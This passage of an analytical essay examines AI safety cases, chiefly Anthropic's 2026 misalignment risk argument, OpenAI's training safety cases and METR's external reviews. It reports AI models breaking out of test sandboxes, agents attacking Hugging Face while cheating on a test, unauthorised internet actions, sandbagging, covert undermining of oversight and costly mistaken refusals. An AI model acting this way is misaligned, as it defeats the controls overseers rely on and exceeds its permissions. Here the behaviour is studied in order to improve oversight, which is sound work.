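| Skilled red-teamers cannot find a jailbreak that works on most of the essential questions | Fifty red-teamers with 100 hours each | Real attackers have more skill or patience |
| The company fixes any later jailbreak within a week | Past response times and unannounced drills | The company never hears of the jailbreak |
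| A week's help adds at most 1 in 100,000 to an attacker's chance of success | Uplift trials and expert estimates | The trials used an older, weaker model |
| At most five such people try each year | Police and intelligence records | The authorities notice only a few of those who try |

A developer can answer a defeater with more evidence, repair the safeguard, narrow the claim, or admit that the doubt remains. Anthropic's contractor platforms would have defeated the claim that the filters run everywhere, and a daily check on every platform would be a good repair. Nobody has a comparable answer to the doubt about how many people try. If the true number were fifty instead of five, the model would add a 1 in 2,000 chance each year, five times the limit, but the red-team results would be the same. A reviewer who reads only those results could easily miss this problem, which is much easier to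 see when the developer has written out the whole argument.

### Cannot, prevented, or will not

A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a given harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not cause it even if it could. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues call these inability, control and trustworthiness arguments. Buhl and colleagues also discuss these kinds of argument.

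An inability argument needs tests that the model fails, and evidence that the testers tried hard to make it succeed. A model that fails a virology exam with a simple prompt may pass it with better instructions, further training or access to scientific software. If the testers have tried all of these and the model still can't do the work, the argument is strong, because it holds whatever the model's goals are and however many attackers there are.

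Inability arguments weaken as models improve, because each release brings models' capabilities closer to dangerous levels. Claude Opus 4 was already close to Anthropic's uplift threshold in 2025. The evidence also gets weaker, because as models saturate existing tests, the developer needs harder ones and may eventually run out of tests that are both safe to run and too hard for the model. A more capable model might also be able to underperform on purpose (sandbagging).

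A control argument starts by assuming that someone or something will attempt the harm. The evidence comes from red-teaming the filters against misuse and testing whether sandboxes and monitors would hold if a misaligned model worked against them. In June 2026, OpenAI might have argued that its test agents were safe because they could not reach the internet. That argument would have been wrong, because the shared software store had flaws that nobody had found. Control arguments need new tests whenever a model becomes more capable, but they can last longer than inability arguments because the developer can strengthen the safeguards too.

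A trustworthiness argument needs evidence of what a model would do if it had a real chance to cause serious harm, but the developer can't safely create that chance. The developer relies instead on simulated situations, a review of what the training rewarded, and attempts to read the model's internal activity. This evidence is weaker if the model can recognise a test. The argument also doesn't cover every way people might use the model, because a trustworthy model can still be tricked into helping an attacker.

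Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues add a fourth argument, deference, for much more powerful systems. People would rely on the judgement of AI advisers that had proved credible. The developer would still need the other arguments, because it would first have to establish that the advisers were trustworthy.

In practice, developers combine these arguments. A company might say that a model is probably too weak to carry out a long sabotage plan, that monitors would probably catch an attempt, and that the model has shown no tendency to try. The combination is stronger than any one argument as long as no single mistake would undermine them all.

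### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a detailed argument of this combined sort. It covers Claude Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, known only as Model 2, that Anthropic uses internally. The threat is that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with those systems or with the organisation's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, it might alter the results of safety research.

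Anthropic considers eight pathways to such harm. A model could undermine safety research by holding back effort or by targeted sabotage. It could help future misaligned models by planting weaknesses in code or by corrupting their training data. It could escape to outside computers, or keep running without permission inside Anthropic. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

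*Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, paraphrases the definitions that the argument depends on. A particular computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for the model. Honest mistakes do not count. Misalignment is pervasive if it occurs across a broad range of inputs, in which case Anthropic would expect to see it during training or testing. It is context-dependent if the conditions that bring it out are narrow enough for testers to miss. It is known if there is reason to think it probably exists.

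Anthropic divides the expected harm from these pathways into three parts: known misalignment, unknown pervasive misalignment and unknown context-dependent misalignment. It then breaks down each part in the same way:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would cause if nothing stopped it × share of that harm that safeguards fail to stop

An online essay, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, works out which of Anthropic's claims supports each factor.

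| Type of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if nothing stopped it | Share that safeguards fail to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low expected harm, combining chance and severity (Claim 4) | See left | Low (Claim 5) |

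Claims 7 and 8 deal with harm outside the table. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, so pathways that Anthropic has not listed pose little risk. Claim 8 is that misalignment that a person or an AI system has engineered on purpose poses low risk.

For Claim 2, Anthropic argues that the misbehaviour it has seen was not catastrophic and came from models trying too hard to complete a task. Claim 3 rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to misbehave, a review of how the current models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic judges pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each kind of evidence, and "very unlikely" based on all four together. The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the four could not all be wrong for the same reason.

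For most harm inside Anthropic, Claim 5 depends on a chain of four steps. A model would probably need many attempts to cause the harm, some of those attempts would probably happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitors would probably detect at least one, and staff would probably then stop the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 66% of the time.

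Anthropic is less confident about Claim 6. If a model were misaligned across a broad range of inputs and nobody had noticed, there would be little reason to trust the people and tools that had missed it. Mowshowitz rejects the claim for roughly this reason. Most of the case against pervasive misalignment therefore depends on Claim 3, that such misalignment probably doesn't exist.

### How much rests on Claim 1

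Claim 1, which is not in the table but which several other claims depend on, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. These are abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. The evidence is largely from tests in which the models were poor at complex reasoning that did not appear in their written thoughts.

Anthropic's assessments and monitoring of earlier models have found no sign of severe misalignment. This is evidence that there was none only if Anthropic would probably have noticed a problem, and Claim 1 is its reason for thinking so. If Claim 1 is false, the searches behind Claims 2, 3 and 4 become much less informative and the monitoring behind Claim 5 becomes less reliable. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would then fail too.

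Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has context-dependent misalignment, a 1% chance that this would lead to a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 10% chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Without Claim 1, an assessor might raise the chance of misalignment to 40% and the chance that the safeguards fail to 80%. The risk would then be 32 times as high, even though the 1% estimate had not changed.

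Claim 1 is hard to test conclusively because a model with strong covert capabilities might not reveal them in the tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument. Evidence from the models' internal activity helps, since it doesn't depend on what a model writes, and Mowshowitz finds it somewhat reassuring. He thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now but expects it to become less so as models improve, which is a weakness of any inability argument.

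The essay on the risk model finds Anthropic's support for Claim 7 unsatisfying, since it amounts to saying that the company tried hard to think of pathways and found these eight. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic designed its defences with these pathways in mind, so success against those eight is weak evidence that the defences would stop a ninth. He also thinks the threat model focuses too much on intentional harm. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and he sees most of the damage as a by-product.

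The list is still useful because critics can point out what is missing from it. That would be much harder if Anthropic had said only that it had considered all plausible threats.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from this threat as "very low". In April, it kept that rating but judged the risk to be higher than for previous models. In its August report, it raised the rating to "low" and attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

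Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the disclosures in order. On July 30, the company reported the first three of four break-ins by its models during tests. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts from the UK test when it published the Risk Report.

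By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic thought its main claims still supported a rating of "very low" after the incidents, but it chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. For example, according to the essay on the risk model, the Hugging Face attack made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment would appear only in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Raising the rating for this reason makes sense, because an assessor who has just seen models do something unexpected should trust the whole argument a little less, even without knowing which step is wrong.

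Mowshowitz also notes that Claim 8 would have prevented a "very low" rating anyway. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tentatively agreed with "low", though mainly because the models' abilities were limited.

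### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Most proposals for AI safety cases concern the decision to release a model, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any release decision. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines therefore call for safety documentation before a training run continues, and describe full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

The technical part of the documentation covers alignment, containment and monitoring, as 卜淑情 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. For alignment, staff and AI agents look for training tasks that reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. For containment, red-teamers keep attacking the sandboxes and the systems that host them, and OpenAI keeps records of its agents' actions that nobody can alter. For monitoring, the training run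 pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline.

Once the team has written its safety case, a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for a run are also accountable for its safety case, and this counts in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can see the documents, and auditors must have enough access to check them.

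OpenAI also wants a plan for pausing every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Such a plan might have changed what happened in July, when testing resumed two days after the discovery that agents controlled the software store. A team with a written safety case would have had to explain why it still believed the sandbox would hold before it resumed testing.

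After a serious incident, researchers are supposed to run experiments to find out how training produced the behaviour. OpenAI would then publish the findings and the changes it made, which could give other developers defeaters to check against their own safety cases. However, the dissenting colleague and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI. Leaders can refuse to approve a weak argument, but the guidelines set no numerical limit on risk and don't define how strong an argument must be to be adequate.

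In November, OpenAI extended the approach from training to release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. The arguments can change between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment, which is a control argument. Before staff use a model, OpenAI also tests the model's alignment, because a model that works on the company's own code and data can't stay in a sealed sandbox. After release, the safeguards also have to handle malicious users and far more conversations than staff could read.

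### What established practice would change

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that safety cases for frontier AI have departed from established assurance practice, the methods older industries use to justify confidence in a system. It proposes rebuilding these safety cases on those methods.

In industries such as nuclear power, engineers normally begin with a hazard analysis. They go through the whole system, including its operators and maintenance procedures, and ask what would happen if each part failed, acted late or did the wrong thing. They derive safety requirements from the answers while they can still change the design, then keep the safety case up to date for as long as the system is in use. AI developers have more often started with a nearly finished model and a few catastrophic scenarios, then looked for evidence that the model was too weak or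 too well guarded to bring them about.

When assessing the bioweapon filters, a developer that begins with the model will spend most of its effort on uplift trials and jailbreaks. A hazard analysis would also cover the settings that control the filters, the vendors that vet contractors and the staff who respond to alerts, so it would have had a good chance of finding the lapse on the contractor platforms.

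Older methods also have limits when engineers apply them to AI. A hazard analysis works best when engineers know what each part is supposed to do and how it can fail, as they do for a valve or a shutdown switch. Nobody understands the workings of an AI model that well, so for the model itself, developers still depend on tests and on claims like Anthropic's Claim 1.

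## Reviewing the argument and allowing for its errors

The risk figure at the end of a safety case applies only if the argument behind it is sound. When the figure is very small, most of the actual risk can come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, allow for this by splitting the risk into two parts:

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance the argument is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

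Suppose experts calculate that a disaster has a 1 in a billion chance of happening. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experts' argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in a million to the total risk, while the experts' calculation adds only about 1 in a billion. The argument therefore supports a risk of about 1 in a million, a thousand times the experts' figure. If they refined their calculation and got 1 in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

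A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic, since Ord and colleagues concluded from retraction data that at least that share of scientific papers are seriously flawed. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the bomb's ingredients. Mistakes can also make a risk look too high, but when the estimate is 1 in a billion, correcting a mistake can raise it much more than lower it.

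In the made-up safety case for bioweapon filters, the estimated added risk of a pandemic was 1 in 20,000 a year, against a limit of 1 in 10,000. Suppose the model without filters would add a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, and a reviewer uses that figure as the risk if the argument is flawed. With a 10% chance of a flaw, the total risk is about 1 in 7,000 a year, which is over the limit. The reviewer would need to be about 95% confident in the argument for the model to pass.

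A flaw in an argument for safety only removes one reason for confidence, and others may remain, so a critic who assumed that any flaw means disaster would be misusing the formula. One way to keep the second part of the sum from being arbitrary is to use the risk without the safeguard, as in the filter example.

### The collider case

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, some people feared it would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. Standard theory predicts that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. In case that theory was wrong, the physicists Giddings and Mangano added an argument from astronomy. Cosmic rays should already have made similar black holes on Earth, but most of those would have flown straight through, whereas a collider might make slow ones that stayed. Giddings and Mangano looked instead at white dwarfs and neutron stars,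 which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Such stars have survived for a very long time, so the collider probably cannot make black holes that could quickly destroy the Earth.

Ord and colleagues praised the thoroughness of this work but did not think it should settle the matter alone. They thought that the physical theories could all be inadequate, the models of the stars could be wrong, or the report could contain a miscalculation. Someone also had to estimate the chance of a flaw and the risk if there was one. Deciding how many expected deaths would be acceptable was also necessary, and that is not a question only for physicists. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this hardly tests their point, because even if the risk of disaster had been 1 in a million, one would almost certainly not have happened.

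The physicists' best protection against error was having more than one argument. A second argument helps most if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. Many of Anthropic's arguments about misalignment share a large weakness, because they depend on its models lacking strong covert capabilities.

### How safety cases go wrong

The Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan had fuel pipes close to a very hot air duct. BAE Systems wrote most of the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. Preparing it was the best chance to spot the danger, but Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found the safety case "riddled with errors". BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

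Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and to come from the people who run the equipment. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", since that name might make the people writing them more inclined to look for risks.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the task itself of showing that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. A team trying to show that a chatbot's filters work will probably count the attacks they block, while a team trying to show that they don't work has more reason to ask whether anyone has switched them off, as Anthropic had on its contractor platforms.

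Weak reasoning is also common in safety cases that did not end in a disaster. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) surveys real safety arguments and lists fallacies such as circular reasoning, leaving out key evidence and using a word in two senses. "Safe" could easily be used in two senses, meaning "passed our tests" in the evidence and "will not cause a catastrophe" in the conclusion.

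Putting a number on confidence in a safety argument may not help much. Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined published methods for calculating how much confidence such an argument deserves, and showed that they can give implausible answers. The methods' inventors had mostly supported them with a worked example that gave a sensible answer.

There is also little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. Leveson found that most papers on the subject explain how to write one or offer opinions. Better evidence would be hard to get because major accidents are rare, and a country that starts to require safety cases usually changes its inspections and equipment around the same time, as Britain did offshore after Piper Alpha. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to treat a safety case as proof of safety, but it doesn't favour any alternative, since there would be just as little data on a checklist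 or an expert's say-so.

### Paying people to refute the argument

Confirmation bias is less of a problem if somebody else gains from finding the mistakes. In 2000 the physicist Francesco Calogero proposed that one group of experts should assess a collider's safety while a second genuinely tried to prove it dangerous. OpenAI's rule that a colleague must write a dissenting report on each safety case is a mild version of this. In a stronger version, outsiders would be paid for every serious flaw they found, as Anthropic already pays hackers for universal jailbreaks, and the developer would not choose who takes part.

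If such reviewers find nothing, the value of their approval depends on how reliably they catch flaws, as with a monitor that raises no alarm. In the filter example, a clean review by people who catch 80% of flaws would lower the total risk to about 1 in 14,000, which is under the limit. If the reviewers catch only 20%, the risk would still be over the limit after a clean review.

A developer could plant mistakes in a copy of the safety case to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch, much as it can plant secret goals in models to test an audit. This test would have exposed an adviser who approved reports without opening them.

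### What METR found in Anthropic's arguments

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments since October 2025, when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In May 2026, it published its original review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research in any field was very low, and had based this partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about the overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

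METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that came after the report, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. From the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. The headline "METR agrees with Anthropic" would have been accurate but left out METR's finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

The October review of the misalignment argument had a similar result. Jurkovic and colleagues tentatively agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's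 monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Like any inability argument, this one will weaken as models improve, and the reviewers had doubts about the two things that would then have to replace it.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change while Anthropic was checking the text. Still, because Anthropic had a veto, readers cannot know whether they would have seen a harsher review.

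METR had far more access for its next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low. However, METR thinks the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger, but a developer that recognises the warning late has less time to prepare.

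According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations. The public therefore had to trust METR's account in November, and that account relied on data that METR had taken on trust from Anthropic in October.

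Anthropic also included a review by Claude in the August Risk Report. An AI reviewer may well catch miscounted survey answers, but its opinion of whether Claude models are hiding anything is worth much less, because a model that was hiding something would have a reason to approve the report.

### Should AI progress wait for safety cases?

METR can criticise Anthropic's argument but cannot stop the company from going ahead. Some people in the industry would give auditors that power. Under safety-case-based pacing, before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors were not convinced, the company would have to halt development until it had dealt with their concerns.

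Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that safety-case-based pacing would focus on the wrong thing and act too late. Even a company that never deployed a dangerous model could have its methods stolen by someone who would deploy one. He compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and intending to brake near the edge, which is unwise even if the driver knows where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected. A promise to stop later is also harder for rivals to believe than stopping now, and the plan might discourage companies from running tests that reveal dangerous behaviour.

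Westover's other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. The auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let the work continue, and he expects them to approve dangerous models. He also worries about the opposite mistake, a pause so long that an adversary builds powerful AI first.

He would rather have the US government restrict AI research directly for now. It could, for example, bar companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or limit how much computing power they use for that research. Meanwhile, companies would improve their security and researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment. He thinks the Hugging Face attack and recent security failures are already enough evidence that continuing at full speed is unsafe.

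Part of this criticism applies only to a narrow version of the idea. OpenAI's safety cases cover training and internal use as well as release, and Anthropic's standard for known weapons covers attackers who steal the model. A regulator could require a company to present its argument about theft before training a model that attackers would want to steal.

The lack of a convincing method is a harder problem, and METR's verdict on Anthropic's evidence supports Westover here. But if no company can make a convincing case, a rule that puts the burden of proof on developers should stop them all. The rule fails in the way he fears only if the auditors give in. A cap on computing power would give them less room to do so, since computing power is easier to measure than safety. But somebody will eventually have to decide whether to lift the cap, and will need an argument that the next model is safe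 enough. It seems sensible to use blunt limits while the arguments are poor, and to relax the limits only when the arguments improve.

### Reviewers inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors in banks. In October, six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analysis the METR staff publish.

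In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers that it is not. Unlike a bank supervisor, who has the power of the state behind them, METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

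Because of those ties, METR's opinion that the risk is low perhaps deserves somewhat less weight, but its harsh criticism of Anthropic's evidence deserves more or less full weight. A reviewer with friends at the company might go easy on it, but would be unlikely to invent a miscounted survey answer.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are more restrictive than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models and says this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment and controls its own report, but it cannot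 publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be the models the public most needs to know about, since one of the worst incidents of 2026 began in a pre-release test. The board's safety committee will receive the unredacted findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models try to subvert the company's control over them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of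 assessors, but finds that it falls short of Altman's promise and thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object most to the limits on talking to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list, and no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says employees "tell you what you're missing". An assessor who reads only documents might never hear about a resumed test that worried the on-call staff. OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the access over time.

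*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay is reasonable for a security hole that others could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that a safety argument is weak, because the public can't be harmed by learning that and may want to know before the next release.

### Questions for a reviewer

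A reviewer who has a safety case to judge, or a member of the public reading somebody else's review, could begin with these questions:

- How likely is it that the argument is wrong, and how large would the risk be in that case?
- Which claim would bring down the most others if it were false? Does any of the evidence for it not depend on the model behaving honestly?
- Did the developer look for hazards before it decided to go ahead, or only afterwards?
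- Who tried to refute the argument, how much time did they have, and what did they stand to gain?
- Where a search found nothing, how often has the same search found problems that someone planted?
- Does the evidence apply to this version of the model, on every platform where it runs?
- What did the reviewers ask to see and not get?
- Could the developer have blocked or delayed the review, or ended the reviewers' access?
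- Do the reviewers agree with the argument, or only with its conclusion?
- What discovery would make the developer withdraw the safety case, and who would then have the power to stop the model?

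## Working out what a safeguard is worth from uncertain odds

Even when a reviewer agrees that the residual risk is low, someone has to decide whether another safeguard is worth its cost. Homeowners face a similar decision about insurance. Suppose a $400,000 house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down each year, and a policy costs $600 a year. The expected loss is $400 a year, which is less than the premium, but the policy is still worth buying for a family that a fire would ruin. If ten years pass without a fire, the family will have paid $6,000 and received no payout, but it won't have wasted the money, because it had to decide before it knew whether there would be a fire.

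Ten years without an attack would not show that a bioweapon filter was a waste. But a company selling insurance against alien invasion could make the same argument about its policies, so the argument supports the filter only if the risk of an attack was large enough to justify it in the first place.

The value of a safeguard depends on how well it works as well as how likely the harm is. Insurance pays out after a fire but does nothing to prevent one, whereas a safeguard is more like a sprinkler system, which is no use if it fails. Slate uses the example of a dangerous bend in a road, where warning signs make accidents less likely and a crash barrier makes them less severe. Filters likewise make harm from AI less likely, and a system for shutting models down quickly makes it less severe.

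### The break-even probability

Let p be the yearly chance of the target failure without the safeguard, L the loss it would cause, e the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and C the safeguard's yearly cost. The expected benefit is p × L × e, which exceeds the cost if p is higher than the break-even probability:

break-even probability = C / (L × e)

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and removes half the risk of a $1 trillion loss. The break-even probability of that loss is $100 million / ($1 trillion × 0.5), or 1 in 5,000 a year. For a $10 billion loss, it is 1 in 50.

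People then only have to agree on whether the probability is above the threshold. If one expert says 1 in 2,000 and another says 1 in 20, their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both should want the safeguard against the $1 trillion loss. They would disagree about the same safeguard against the $10 billion loss, so better evidence would be useful there. Anyone who won't give a probability but rejects the safeguard against the $1 trillion loss because of its cost is acting as if the chance were below 1 in 5,000.

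The same disaster could cause both losses. A pandemic might cost the world $1 trillion but the developer only $10 billion, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If the yearly chance were 1 in 500, the safeguard would be well worth its cost for the public but a bad investment for the developer.

American security agencies have used break-even analysis because the government expects them to weigh the costs and benefits of new rules, but they cannot count the attacks a rule would prevent. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, describes how the Transportation Security Administration analysed four attack scenarios this way for one rule.

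A safeguard's effectiveness can also be unknown. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, studied a plan to require travel documents at US land borders. They used an insurance industry model to estimate the expected loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year. The rule would have to cut that loss by 7% to 13% to cover its cost, or by twice those percentages if the threat were half as large. They point out that the rule may not achieve this reduction.

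Protecting one target may send attackers to another. If 90% of the attackers a filter stops would succeed with an unprotected model, a filter that seemed to remove half the risk removes only 5% of it. The break-even probability in the $1 trillion example then rises from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500.

### Counting the costs

Computing power is the easiest cost to measure. Monitoring adds a compute cost of about 20% at OpenAI, though this varies substantially between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, a spokesperson said that the cost reflects internal research. At 20%, a developer that spent $2 billion a year on the runs it monitored would spend $400 million on monitoring. If monitoring halved the risk of a $1 trillion loss, it would break even if the chance of that loss without monitoring were 1 in 1,250 a year.

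Delay is harder to put a monetary value on. OpenAI says that securing its research environments caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of a developer's lost revenue is not a loss to society, because customers may buy from a competitor instead. But if the delay holds up a new drug, patients wait longer for it, and competitors may have no substitute.

Mistaken refusals add up too. Anthropic's newer filters refused 0.05% of requests in ordinary use. On a service with a billion requests a day, that would be 500,000 refusals a day. If nearly all were mistakes and each wasted a dollar's worth of someone's time, they would cost about $180 million a year, more than the safeguard costs in the first example.

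Safeguards can also cause deaths. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* attributes 2,300 extra American road deaths by the end of 2003 to the fear of flying and the inconvenience of added passenger screening. At $10 million a life, a typical figure in US regulation, those deaths cost $23 billion. Many of these people would have avoided planes even without the screening, so the screening accounts for only part of that cost.

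The calculation should subtract any everyday benefits from the safeguard's cost. If a $100 million monitoring system also prevented $60 million a year in ordinary security breaches, its net cost would be $40 million, and the break-even probability for the $1 trillion loss would fall from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 12,500.

### Jones's estimate for existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to the risk that AI kills everyone. If a life is worth $10 million, sparing one person a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000. That is more than the United States produces per person in a year, so even a 1% risk to everyone could justify enormous spending.

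How enormous depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which the danger either strikes or passes. If the person spends x on safety, the risk of extinction is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the baseline case, the risk is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The model includes no value for future generations.

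The best choice here is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as the present population.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including an initial risk drawn from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the simulations and zero in about 33%. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) notes that 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told him that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

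The zeros come from simulations in which the risk is very small or the spending does little good. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best amount to spend under Jones's formula is zero whenever the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%. The average of 8.1% therefore depends heavily on treating every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely. It also averages amounts that were each chosen with the simulation's values known, whereas a real government has to choose one amount without knowing them.

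The least certain assumption may be how effectively spending reduces risk, since nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research lowers the risk of extinction. The model is most convincing as a reply to people who think large sums are justified only for those who care about the distant future or expect doom, because in the model a 1% risk to people alive today is enough to justify them if the spending is effective.

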